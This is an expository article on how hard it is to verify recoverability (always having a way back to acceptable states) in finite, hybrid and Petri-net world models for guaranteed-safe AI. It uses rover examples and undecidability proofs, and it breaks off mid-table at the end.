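# How hard it is to check recoverability in large, continuous and hybrid world models

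## What a verifier is asked to prove when it checks recoverability

A system is recoverable if, from every state it can reach, there is still a way back to an acceptable state. An aircraft whose landing gear can always come down again is recoverable in this sense, while a rover that can drive into a crater and never climb out is not. In formal verification, a program called a verifier takes a mathematical description of a system and tries to prove that the description has a given property. How hard this is for recoverability depends on how rich the description is and on what exactly counts as a way back. The proof takes seconds for a small description but can take impractically long for larger ones, and for some kinds of description no general method exists.

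The question matters to guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for building AI systems with high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. These proposals rely on a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The proof therefore applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". The feasibility of the whole programme is disputed. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt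 Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models suited to formal analysis as well as to prediction.

### Why "a way back" is a candidate specification

A safety specification that lists every harm is hard to write. Requiring that the system can always recover takes less, because the specification only has to describe which states count as recovered. It also leaves the system free to do anything that keeps those states reachable.

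Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, came to recoverability by studying exploration. Classical exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can eventually get the agent from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break before they had explored much. It uses ergodicity to define safety instead, so the agent may explore only where it would still be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a related rule on a simulated rover whose map had a crater with no way out. The rover that followed the rule explored around the crater without entering it, while one that ignored the ability to return soon reached a state with no safe path to its next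 target. The experiments also showed that being able to return is not enough, because the route back may be dangerous. A specification can address this by counting only return routes that stay within safe states.

The requirement that a system always stay recoverable is harder to meet the longer the system runs, because the risk at each step accumulates. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting them, divides states into recoverable ones and absorbing ones, from which no sequence of admissible actions leads back. If ε<sub>τ</sub> is the chance of falling into an absorbing state at step τ, the chance of still being recoverable after t steps is the product of the factors (1 − ε<sub>τ</sub>). This product tends to zero if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive number. At a constant risk of one in a thousand, it is about 37% after 1,000 steps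 and below 1% after 5,000.

Recent work on AI agents addresses the same concern more practically. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts software agents' actions into five classes by the means of recovery the deployment declares, so that a gate can decide which actions need a question before they run. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) designs a runtime layer that stores saved work separately from the evidence that it is fit for reuse. The layer also ties each approval to a specific version, so that an old approval does not carry over unnoticed to changed content. These systems deal with individual actions, or with failures as they happen, whereas a verifier for guaranteed-safe AI must establish before deployment that every reachable state of the model has a way back.

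### States, paths and three operators

The simplest kind of world model is a transition system, which has a set of states, a start state, and transitions (arrows from each state to the states that can come next). Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), require every state to have at least one outgoing arrow, so a system that has stopped gets an arrow from its last state back to itself. A path, or run, is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows. A state is reachable if some path from the start leads to it. The recovery set, R, contains the states that count as recovered.

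Take three states: a charger, a plain and a crater.

> charger ⇄ plain → crater → crater → …

The rover starts at the charger and can go back and forth between the charger and the plain. It can also go from the plain into the crater, whose only arrow leads back to itself. R contains only the charger.

Computation tree logic, the notation of Clarke and colleagues, has operators for statements about such diagrams:

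- EF p holds in a state if at least one path from it reaches a state where p holds.
- AF p holds in a state if every path from it reaches a state where p holds.
- AG p holds in a state if p holds at every state on every path from it.

In the diagram, EF R holds at the charger and on the plain, and fails in the crater. AF R fails on the plain, because one path from there enters the crater and stays there. The states where EF R holds make up the recovery region. A reachable state outside that region is a trap state, and here the crater is the only one.

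Combining two operators gives the central formula, AG EF R, here called branching recoverability. It means that every reachable state has a path to R. It fails exactly when EF AG ¬R holds (¬R means "not in R"), that is, when some reachable state has no path to R.

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, call this formula a recovery property and illustrate it with a controller for aircraft landing gear, modelled on a bug they had found in real machine code. The controller has eight states, written as three bits, and a leading 1 means that the gear is up. If the aircraft loses power in flight with the gear up, the controller restarts in state 000 when power returns, while the pilot's lever still points to "retract". The controller then moves through 011 to 111, after which it cannot lower the gear unless someone switches it off and on again. Ordinary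 test flights would miss this fault because normal operation never triggers it, but checking AG EF "gear down" finds it.

### A rover with a battery

A slightly more complex rover is described by two numbers, its distance x from the charger and its charge b. Its top speed is 1 unit of distance per second. The battery holds up to 20 units of charge and loses 1 unit per second away from the charger, even when the rover waits. The rover can recharge at the charger. If b reaches 0 anywhere else, the rover stays there forever. R means "at the charger with b at least 0".

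The recovery region is the set of states with b ≥ x. Driving straight home takes x seconds and uses x units of charge, so any rover in this region can get back. Away from the charger, b falls by 1 every second while x falls by at most 1, so b − x never grows. A rover that starts with b < x therefore runs out of charge before it reaches the charger.

An unrestricted rover fails branching recoverability. It can leave with a full battery and drive outwards for 12 seconds, reaching x = 12 with b = 8, four units less than it needs to get home. A rover that moves only to states with b ≥ x satisfies the property, because all its reachable states then lie in the recovery region. On a straight trip out, this rover must turn round by distance 10.

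### Four versions of the property

AG EF R is one of several ways to state "a way back remains" precisely. The table compares it with three others and shows which rovers satisfy each one. Each rover starts at the charger with a full battery, and each step lasts one second.

| Version | What it requires | Free rover | Careful rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching recoverability (AG EF R) | From every reachable state, some path reaches R | Fails | Holds |
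| Bounded recoverability | From every state reachable within m steps, some path reaches R within k steps | Holds for m = k = 10; fails for m = 11, whatever k is | Holds for every m if k is at least 10 |
| Enforced recoverability | From every reachable state, the recovering party has a strategy that reaches R whatever the environment does | Fails | Holds |
| Inevitable return (AG AF R) | From every reachable state, every path reaches R | Fails | Holds |

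A system can satisfy the bounded version but fail the unbounded one. In its first ten seconds the free rover cannot get further out than 10 or use more than 10 units of charge, so it can always get home. One second later it may be at x = 11 with b = 9, which is too little charge to get home. In a finite model with N states, the two versions are equivalent once m and k are both N − 1, because no shortest path has more than N − 1 steps.

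The careful rover passes the test of inevitable return only because waiting uses charge. As b falls, the rule b ≥ x forces the rover to return. If waiting used no charge, the rover could stay at distance 5 forever. Inevitable return would then fail, but branching and enforced recoverability would still hold because the rover could head home at any time.

Now suppose the charger is behind a gate that another party controls. If waiting uses no battery, branching recoverability holds, because from every state there is a path on which the gate opens. The operator EF requires only that a path back exists, even if that path depends on what the environment does. Enforced recoverability fails, because the other party may keep the gate shut forever. If waiting drains the battery, a gate that stays shut leaves the rover stranded at b = 0, which is a trap state, so branching recoverability fails too.

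Inevitable return implies enforced recoverability, which in turn implies the branching version. The parked rover and the shut gate show that neither converse holds. For a system that faces opponents or bad luck, an engineer usually wants enforced recoverability, but finding the strategy means solving a game.

Papers differ in what they mean by recovery. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) requires that a vehicle which has dropped to its minimal acceptable level of safety "necessarily returns" to a safer one, which is close to inevitable return. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) checks whether every reachable bad state has a path of at most k steps to a safe one. This limits the length of the path back, but not of the run that led to the bad state. In *On the Complexity of Verification of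 Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* (2021), recoverability means that the system, while it complies with its requirements, never reaches a "point of no return", an acceptable state from which every infinite continuation leads to a critical one. This differs from a trap state, because a system may stay in acceptable states forever, and so never reach a point of no return, yet be unable to get back to R.

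Research on distributed protocols has a parallel pair of terms, which *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (2007) compares. A protocol is self-stabilizing if every execution eventually leads to correct behaviour, and weakly stabilizing if some execution does. Both definitions cover every starting configuration, including those the protocol could never reach by itself, so they are stricter than AG AF R and AG EF R respectively. The paper also finds a close relationship between deterministic protocols that stabilize weakly and protocols that stabilize with probability 1. The reason is easy to see in a finite model where chance picks each step and every available transition has a fixed positive probability. If each reachable state has some path to R, the system gets a fresh chance to return every few steps, so it reaches R with probability 1. The existence of a path therefore guarantees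 more when chance picks the steps than when an opponent does.

### Why single runs cannot settle it

Many specifications are conditions on single runs, so a model satisfies them if every run, checked separately, does. "The rover never enters the crater" is one example. Inevitable return is another, since it means that every run visits R infinitely often. Branching recoverability is not a condition on single runs, and a two-state model is enough to prove this.

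Suppose state s lies outside R and state t lies inside it. From s, the system can stay in s or move to t; from t, it can only stay in t. A run that starts at s therefore either stays in s forever or eventually moves to t and remains there. AG EF R holds because the system can move to t at any step while it is in s.

Deleting the exit leaves only the run that stays in s forever, which was already a run of the original model. If some condition on single runs were equivalent to AG EF R, every run of the original model would satisfy it, including the one that stays in s, so the smaller model would satisfy it too. But R is unreachable in the smaller model, so AG EF R fails there. Therefore no condition on single runs, in any notation, is equivalent to AG EF R.

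A verifier cannot tell from a record of what a system did whether it could have returned. For example, a log in which the system stays in s forever is consistent with both models. It also follows that removing behaviour can destroy recoverability, although it can never break a condition on single runs. Removing behaviour can also restore recoverability, as with the careful rover, which is the free rover with some of its moves removed. A verifier that simplifies a model by adding or removing behaviour therefore has to check whether the change could have created or destroyed recoverability.

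Leslie Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* approaches the problem through linear-time logics, whose formulas describe single runs. It gives a method for proving "always possibly" properties of specifications written in TLA, the Temporal Logic of Actions, even though no TLA formula can express them. Lamport opens the paper by questioning the use of knowing that a typed letter *might* appear on the screen. The same doubt applies to recoverability, since a way back may exist but go unused. In a later note on the paper, he answers that such proofs serve as sanity checks on a specification. For example, a model of a cash machine and its user would be wrong if it made pressing a button impossible. Checking recoverability is also useful because a trap state, like the one in the landing-gear controller, makes return impossible.

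### The exact check on a small graph

When a computer can list all states and transitions in memory, checking AG EF R is easy.

1. Search backwards. Mark every state in R, then every state with an arrow into a marked state, and repeat until nothing new turns up. The marked states are the recovery region.
2. Search forwards from the start state in the same way, following the arrows. This gives the reachable states.
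3. Test whether every reachable state lies in the recovery region. If one does not, it is a trap state, and the forward search supplies a path to it.

Each search handles every state and transition at most once, so the running time grows linearly with the total number of states and transitions. Clarke and colleagues proved more generally that checking any formula of computation tree logic takes time at most proportional to that total multiplied by the length of the formula. Their procedure starts with the innermost parts of the formula and works outward, labeling each state with the parts that are true there. In 1986 their program checked systems of several hundred states in seconds, and they thought the technique would be useful for systems of up to a few thousand states.

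If the rover's distance x and charge b are whole numbers from 0 to 20, the model has 441 states. Each state has at most three transitions, in which the rover moves closer to the charger, moves further away or waits. At the charger, refilling replaces moving closer. The backward search marks the 231 states with b ≥ x. Starting from a full battery at the charger, the forward search for the free rover also finds 231 states, those with x + b ≤ 20. Only 121 states are in both sets, so the other 110 reachable states are traps. For the careful rover, the forward search finds only those 121 states, so the test succeeds.

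The crater experiments suggested allowing only paths back that stay within safe states. This restriction does not raise the check's asymptotic complexity, because the backward search just skips unsafe states.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

People usually describe a world model by variables and rules rather than by listing its states, and a description with 30 yes-or-no variables can represent about a billion states. A check that takes time linear in the number of states can therefore still be slow. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the description, and it counts a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length.

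NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may be hard. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take exponential time. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. Each class includes the one before. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. These classes describe the worst case, and particular instances may be much easier.

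A small change to the question can make it computationally harder. Checking whether a fixed finite graph is recoverable takes linear time, but *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* shows that finding the best exploration policy among those that guarantee return is NP-hard. The paper's method searches only some of these policies, which is efficient and keeps the guarantee but may miss the best one.

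Undecidable problems are harder than any in these classes, because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The battery rover's distance and charge are real numbers that change continuously, and it switches between driving, waiting and charging. Models that combine continuous change with such switches are called hybrid automata. The rover is simple enough to check with pencil and paper, but for hybrid automata in general, even whether one state can reach another is undecidable.

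## Why exact reachability is undecidable for hybrid models

A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, such as driving and waiting, and a fixed number of real-valued variables that change continuously. In the definition that Asarin, Mysore and colleagues (2011), in *Low Dimensional Hybrid Systems*, use, the model-builder also specifies:

- a flow for each mode, usually a differential equation, which gives the rate at which each variable changes;
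- an invariant for each mode, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there;
- jumps between modes, which take no time;
- a guard for each jump, the condition under which the automaton may take it;
- a reset for each jump, which gives the variables their new values.

A state consists of a mode and a value for each variable. The automaton can stay in a mode for any length of time that the invariant allows, and it must leave before the invariant fails.

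The battery rover fits this format. For simplicity, we assume it drives at full speed or not at all. A dot over a variable stands for its rate of change.

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | ẋ = 0, ḃ = 0 | x = 0 | To Out at any time |
| Out | ẋ = 1, ḃ = −1 | b ≥ 0 | To Wait or Back at any time; to Stranded if b = 0 and x > 0 |
| Wait | ẋ = 0, ḃ = −1 | b ≥ 0 | To Out or Back at any time; to Stranded if b = 0 and x > 0 |
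| Back | ẋ = −1, ḃ = −1 | b ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 | To Out or Wait at any time; to Docked if x = 0, with the reset b := 20; to Stranded if b = 0 and x > 0 |
| Stranded | ẋ = 0, ḃ = 0 | none | none |

Recharging is the jump from Back to Docked. Its guard is x = 0, and its reset fills the battery instantly. The careful rover has the same table, with b ≥ x added to the invariants of Out, Wait and Back.

A hybrid automaton is a transition system with an arrow for each jump and an arrow for each length of time it can spend flowing, so the definitions of EF R and AG EF R carry over unchanged. The exact check no longer works, because no computer can list uncountably many states, but a verifier can search backwards using whole sets of states. For the rover, the search starts from x = 0. The first round adds every state in Back with b ≥ x, the second adds the states in Out and Wait with b ≥ x, and the third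 adds nothing, so the search stops with the right recovery region. For some other automata, every round adds new states and the search never stops.

### A computer stored in two real numbers

No algorithm can decide exact reachability for every hybrid model, however clever its search. The proof is a reduction, which shows that any such algorithm could also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

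The reduction uses a very simple computer, the two-counter machine. It has a program with numbered lines and two counters, C and D, which can hold any whole number from 0 up. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or chooses the next line based on whether it is 0. Such a machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so its halting problem is undecidable too.

Two real numbers are enough to store the whole machine. The trick is to represent the counter value n by 2<sup>−n</sup>, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. When the machine is in line q, the point that represents it is

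> x = 2q + 2<sup>−C</sup>, y = 2<sup>−D</sup>.

Since 2<sup>−C</sup> is greater than 0 and at most 1, x lies between 2q and 2q + 1, and each line of the program has its own strip of the plane. Each step of the machine then moves the point by a rule that only multiplies by constants and adds constants. A map that applies one such rule in each of finitely many regions is called piecewise affine. For the counter C, with r as the next line, the rules are:

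- **Increment.** Adding 1 to C halves 2<sup>−C</sup>, so the new x is 2r + (x − 2q)/2.
- **Decrement.** Subtracting 1 from C doubles 2<sup>−C</sup>, so the new x is 2r + 2(x − 2q).
- **Zero test.** If C is 0, then x − 2q is 1; otherwise it is at most 1/2. The map cuts the strip at 3/4. Above the cut the new x is 2r + (x − 2q), and below it the new x is 2s + (x − 2q), where s is the line to go to if C is not 0.

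Suppose the machine is in line 5 with C = 2, so x = 10.25. Incrementing C and going to line 6 takes x to 12 + 0.125 = 12.125. Decrementing C instead would take x to 12 + 0.5 = 12.5. A zero test would show that C is not 0, because 0.25 is below 3/4. The rules for D act on y in the same way, while x moves to the strip of the next line.

Mitra's *Reachability analysis* gives a short program that multiplies 2 by 3. Lines 1 and 2 each add 1 to C, lines 3 to 5 each add 1 to D, line 6 subtracts 1 from C, line 7 goes back to line 3 unless C is 0, and line 8 halts. The point starts at (3, 1) and reaches (6.25, 1) after two steps. It first reaches line 7 at (14.5, 0.125), which stands for C = 1 and D = 3. After twelve steps it is at (17, 1/64), so the machine has halted in line 8 with C = 0 and D = 6.

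The map leaves points in the halting strip where they are, and the point enters that strip if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem if it could tell whether a point ever enters a given region, for every piecewise-affine map and every starting point. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) recounts that Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved undecidability for such maps in two dimensions in 1994.

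To run a map of this kind on a hybrid automaton, Asarin and colleagues add a timer that rises from 0 to 1 while the other variables stay constant. When the timer reaches 1, a jump applies the right piece of the map and resets the timer to 0. One mode and three variables are enough for the machine above.

The same example shows that branching recoverability is also undecidable. Let R be the halting strip. Only one path leads from the start, and it never leaves R after entering it, so EF R and AG EF R each hold at the start exactly when the machine halts. The next section examines how much harder branching recoverability is than reachability.

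### Clocks and one variable with two rates

The resets in this construction double and halve real numbers, which few physical devices do in an instant. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proved that reachability is still undecidable for a class of automata without such resets. All but one of the variables in these automata are clocks, which always rise at rate 1. The remaining variable, z, has two possible rates, which may be any two different rational numbers. Guards compare variables only with constants, jumps reset variables only to 0, and every variable stays within a bounded range.

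The automaton does arithmetic by letting time pass. Suppose the variable z can rise at rate 2 or rate 1, and the automaton works in rounds of 4 seconds. A clock c stores the counter value n as 2<sup>1−n</sup>, so c = 2 represents 0 and c = 1 represents 1. The clock resets to 0 whenever it reaches 4, so it returns to its old value by the end of the round. Lowering the counter from 1 to 0 means doubling c from 1 to 2, which takes two rounds.

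1. In the first round c starts at 1 and reaches 4 after 3 seconds. At that moment a jump sets both c and z to 0. In the remaining second z rises at rate 2, so the round ends with c = 1 and z = 2.
2. In the second round z rises from 2 at rate 1 and reaches 4 after 2 seconds. At that moment a jump sets c to 0. In the remaining 2 seconds c rises to 2.

Swapping the two rates halves c, which raises the counter by 1. All variables stay bounded, so the unlimited memory comes from the density of the real numbers. There is always another value between 0 and the smallest one used so far.

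Variables with two rates are common in world models. For example, a rover's battery drains quickly while the rover drives and slowly while it waits, and a stopwatch has a rate of 1 when running and 0 when stopped. The result covers both cases.

### The frontier of decidability

Restrictions on flows and resets can make reachability decidable again. The table sets the main decidable classes beside close relatives that have no algorithm.

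| Class of model | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Timed automata: every variable is a clock | PSPACE-complete |
| Initialized rectangular automata: rates lie in fixed intervals, a variable resets whenever its rate interval changes, and nothing compares two variables | PSPACE-complete |
| O-minimal automata: every jump resets every variable without regard to its old value | Decidable for polynomial flows, among others |
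| Clocks and one variable that changes rate without a reset | Undecidable |
| Clocks and one variable with a constant rate other than 1, with comparisons between variables | Undecidable |
| Constant velocity in each polygon of a plane, no resets | Decidable |
| The same in three dimensions | Undecidable |

Reachability is decidable for timed automata because their guards can distinguish only finitely many situations. If all constants are whole numbers, a verifier needs to track only each clock's whole part, up to the largest constant in the model, and the order of the fractional parts. This divides the infinite state space into finitely many regions, which the verifier can search as a finite graph. The number of regions grows exponentially, but the search can generate them one at a time, so it stays within PSPACE.

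Initialized rectangular automata allow imprecise rates. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls at between 2 and 4 centimetres per second while a valve is in one position, and rises at between 1 and 3 while it is in the other. They translate an automaton with n such variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The translation first replaces each variable with two, which track its lowest and highest possible values. Each of these moves at a constant rate between resets, so a rescaled clock can replace it. Rescaling works only because a variable is reset whenever its rate changes.

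In an o-minimal automaton the flows can be much more complicated, but each jump resets the variables to values from a set that does not depend on their old values. Reachability then reduces to finitely many separate questions about whether some flow leads from the values after one jump to the guard of another. For polynomial flows these are questions about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide all such questions. An o-minimal automaton cannot simulate the counter machine, because each jump would erase the machine's memory.

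Neither rover belongs to any of these decidable classes. The distance x has rate 1 on the way out, 0 while waiting and −1 on the way back, and it keeps its value when the rate changes. If the model reset x at each switch, it would no longer record the rover's position. The careful rover also compares b with x, which the rectangular class forbids. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* shows that dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists the same two restrictions as conditions for decidability.

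Having few variables does not guarantee an algorithm either. If a point moves through a plane with a constant velocity in each polygon and never jumps, its path cannot cross itself, so it ends up in a cycle or a spiral that an algorithm can recognise. In three dimensions, paths can pass over and under each other, and reachability becomes undecidable. Jumps make the problem difficult even in the plane. Asarin and colleagues show that reachability for bounded planar systems with affine resets is exactly as hard as reachability for bounded piecewise-affine maps on a line. For maps with a single affine rule, a polynomial-time algorithm exists in any dimension. With two rules, decidability was still open even on a line, according to *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025).

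### Infinite precision and noise

One objection is that no physical system could run these computations. Storing the counter value 100 requires distinguishing 2<sup>−100</sup> from 2<sup>−101</sup>, and any disturbance larger than the gap between them erases the stored value. Martin Fränzle therefore conjectured in 1999 that undecidability arises because hybrid automata can distinguish points in time with infinite precision. If so, there might be an algorithm that decides reachability for slightly noisy models.

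In 2000, Henzinger and Raskin refuted the conjecture in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*. They regard two runs as close if the same events happen in the same order and at nearly the same times. A tube is a set of runs that includes all runs sufficiently close to each of its members. Their noisy version of an automaton accepts a run only if it lies in a tube of runs that the original automaton accepts, except for gaps too small for any measurement to detect.

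Their encoding stores a counter value as an interval instead of an exact number. Three events mark each value: a reference event, then a second event after a delay of d₁, and a third after a delay of d₂ from the reference. For the value 0 the delays must satisfy 1/2 < d₁ < d₂ < 1. If the next pair of delays is d₃ and d₄, the rules are:

> unchanged: d₁ < d₃ < d₄ < d₂
>
> increment: d₁/2 < d₃ < d₄ < d₂/2
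>
> decrement: 2d₁ < d₃ < d₄ < 2d₂

A counter at 0 might have delays of 0.6 and 0.9. After an increment, the new delays may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.45, for example at 0.33 and 0.42. From there, a second increment must put them between 0.165 and 0.21. The delays for the value n always stay between 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup> and 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the ranges for different values never overlap. Because every inequality is strict, the computation stays correct if the timing of all events changes by a small enough amount. An automaton whose guards, resets and rates all use open intervals can enforce these rules, so reachability is undecidable even for automata that never test for exact equality.

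Fränzle's conjecture fails for this kind of noise, which has no fixed size and may be arbitrarily small. Each halting computation tolerates some error, but longer computations generally tolerate less because the intervals keep narrowing relative to the values they encode. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish this noise from discretization, which fixes the smallest detectable difference in advance and in many cases restores decidability. If the rover's sensors and model both round x and b to the nearest tenth, the model is coarser, but its bounded state space has finitely many cells.

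Robustness helps in another way when the property itself has a margin. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) restrict a logic for hybrid systems so that the claims to be proved use strict inequalities such as x > 0, while assumptions use weak ones such as x ≥ 0. A true claim of this kind stays true under sufficiently small changes to the values it mentions. They prove that every true reachability claim in the restricted logic has a proof, even with no limit on how long the system runs or how many jumps it makes, and their argument shows how to find one automatically. This agrees with the result on tubes, because a finite computation proves that the automaton reaches its target if the machine halts, but the search for a proof may go on forever if the machine never halts.

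To always give a definite answer, an algorithm must also be able to confirm that a target is unreachable. Abou El Wafa and Platzer cite earlier work showing that reachability is decidable for restricted classes of robust systems. They also cite δ-decidability, in which answers need to be correct only up to a chosen error δ. According to *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026), deciding reachability for the robust systems it covers is as hard as for timed automata.

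A margin is worth having for recoverability anyway. A rover with b = x can get home in the model, but a slight headwind would strand it. A rule such as b ≥ x + 1 gives up a little range but tolerates small errors in the speed, the battery reading and the model. The cases that are hardest for a verifier to decide are often ones an engineer would reject for having too little margin.

### Universal computation in a fluid

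Reachability can be undecidable even without switching between modes. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field can carry out any computation. A 2026 result showed the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of a viscous fluid. That result belongs to a large collection of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the collection.

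The theorem concerns fluid in a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined, with any fixed, positive, computable viscosity. A procedure takes a program and its input and computes a smooth force on the fluid that stops changing after time 1. The fluid starts at rest and flows smoothly forever, and a marked particle enters a fixed region if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could predict whether the particle arrives for every such force would solve the halting problem.

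The freedom to choose the force does much of the work. The construction starts with a velocity field U that moves the particle as the program requires. It then sets the force to

> f = ∂U/∂t + (U·∇)U − νΔU,

where ν is the viscosity. With this force, U satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations with zero pressure. The harder part is to find a U for which the force is also smooth, computable and eventually constant. Since a flow never merges two particles into one, the simulated machine also keeps a record of its past steps, so that no two of its configurations ever lead to the same next one. The release includes machine-checked proofs of supporting lemmas and a written proof of the main theorem.

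*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that earlier "fluid computers" do not emulate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, in a strict formal sense. This matters little for reachability, because the reduction only needs the machine to halt exactly when the system reaches its target. A more serious limitation, as Xie notes, is that the computation depends on exact positions and has no fixed margin for error. The theorem therefore shows that questions about a realistic law of physics can be undecidable when someone designs the forces, but it gives no reason to expect undecidability in the wind or the sea.

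### What undecidability rules out

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the right answer for every model in a class, but a particular model in the class may still be easy to check. The careful rover lies outside the decidable classes in the table, yet the rule b ≥ x is enough to prove that it can always get home.

An algorithm may also succeed on many models but not all of them. In linear hybrid automata, all conditions and rates obey linear constraints. A search that computes successive sets of reachable states will find any reachable target in these models after finitely many steps. If the target is unreachable, the search may run forever, but it often stops. Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech, a tool built on this search, verified a timing protocol used in Philips audio equipment. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) explains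 that limiting the number of steps makes reachability decidable for piecewise-affine maps.

Undecidability does limit what can be proved. No sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check can prove every true statement of the form "this map never takes this point into the halting strip". If one could, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running the map while listing all possible proofs, until either the point entered the strip or a proof appeared that it never does. For some models, therefore, a verifier will find neither a path nor a proof that none exists.

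Restricting the search to simple proofs does not make the problem decidable. A common way to prove that a system never reaches a bad state is to find an inductive invariant: a set that contains the start, contains no bad state, and has no transition leading out of it. The invariant is polyhedral if the set has only flat faces, as with b ≥ x. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (2026) proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program with linear arithmetic, whether a polyhedral invariant exists. The proof again simulates a two-counter machine and needs only six numerical variables. Checking whether a given polyhedron is an invariant of such a program is routine by comparison, so verification is much easier if the system's designer also supplies the proof.

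## How much harder recoverability is than reachability

If a model can reach its recovery set R, a search will eventually find a path that proves it, even if the model can simulate a computer. If no path exists, the search may run forever. Branching recoverability requires a path from every reachable state, and if there are infinitely many of them, a search that checks them one by one never finishes. Failure is no easier to confirm, because the verifier has to find a trap state and then prove that no path leads from it to R.

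This difficulty appears once the model allows choices. The counter machine in the previous section did not have it, because its single path never left R after entering it.

### A program that must halt on every input

Take a program M that reads a whole number n and then either halts or runs forever. Now build a machine that works in two phases:

1. The machine starts with n = 0. At each step it either adds 1 to n or moves to phase 2.
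2. The machine runs M on n. If M halts, the machine stays in its final state.

R contains the states in which M has halted. For example, n could be a command that an operator sends to the rover, and M could be the program that plans the drive home, so the rover gets home only if M finishes.

For this machine, AG EF R holds exactly when M halts on every input.

- Suppose M halts on every input. Each state in phase 2 belongs to M's run on some n, and that run ends in R. Each state in phase 1 can move to phase 2, so it can reach R too.
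- Suppose M runs forever on some input, say 7. The machine can count to 7 and then start phase 2. From there it has only one path, which never reaches R, so it is in a trap state.

Reachability is a much weaker condition on M. EF R holds at the start if M halts on at least one input, and a search can confirm this by running M on more and more inputs for more and more steps.

The arithmetical hierarchy grades problems by how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate in front of a condition that a computer can check. Reachability means that there exists a path to R, so it is on the first level. Recoverability means that for every path from the start, there exists a continuation to R, so it is on the second level, in the class Π<sub>2</sub>. Whether a program halts on every input is a textbook Π<sub>2</sub>-complete problem, so branching recoverability is Π<sub>2</sub>-complete for machines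 that simulate a computer.

Two choices of M show that no search can confirm every case of recoverability or every case of failure. Let P be any program that takes no input.

- Let M ignore n and run P. Recoverability then fails exactly when P runs forever, so a search that confirmed every failure would also confirm that P runs forever.
- Let M run P for n steps, then halt if P is still running and loop forever if P has finished. M now halts on every input exactly when P runs forever. A search that confirmed every case of recoverability would again confirm that P runs forever.

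Either search would solve the halting problem. A programmer could run it alongside P and wait for one of the two to finish.

Even a perfect reachability checker could not always decide recoverability. A verifier could use it to check each reachable state in turn to see whether it can reach R. This would eventually find any trap state, but if there were none, the verifier might never finish. No other way of using the checker gives the right answer in every case. Limiting the number of steps allowed for returning to R makes the test of each state a finite search, so a verifier can confirm every failure.

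A hybrid automaton can carry out the same two-phase construction, because it may allow two different jumps from the same state. Recoverability is therefore at least this hard for hybrid models in general. Similar questions are undecidable for continuous systems without modes. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* is about whether a system settles to rest from every starting point. It cites a 2026 paper by Liu and Shevchenko on controllability, which usually means that a controller can steer a system from any state to any other. According to that paper's title, controllability of polynomial systems is "not recursively enumerable", so no search can confirm every controllable system.

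### Petri nets and home spaces

Recoverability is decidable for some models with infinitely many states. The best-known example is the Petri net, which describes a system by counting things. *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) lists parallel programs and telecommunication networks among the systems engineers need to model and verify, and mentions uses of Petri nets in chemistry.

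A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove fixed numbers of tokens from some places and add fixed numbers to others. A transition can occur only if the tokens it removes are there. A configuration, or marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

In one example, a fleet of two rovers shares a stock of battery packs, which a drone delivers to them in the field. The Petri net for this fleet has three places: Docked, Out and Packs.

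| Transition | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
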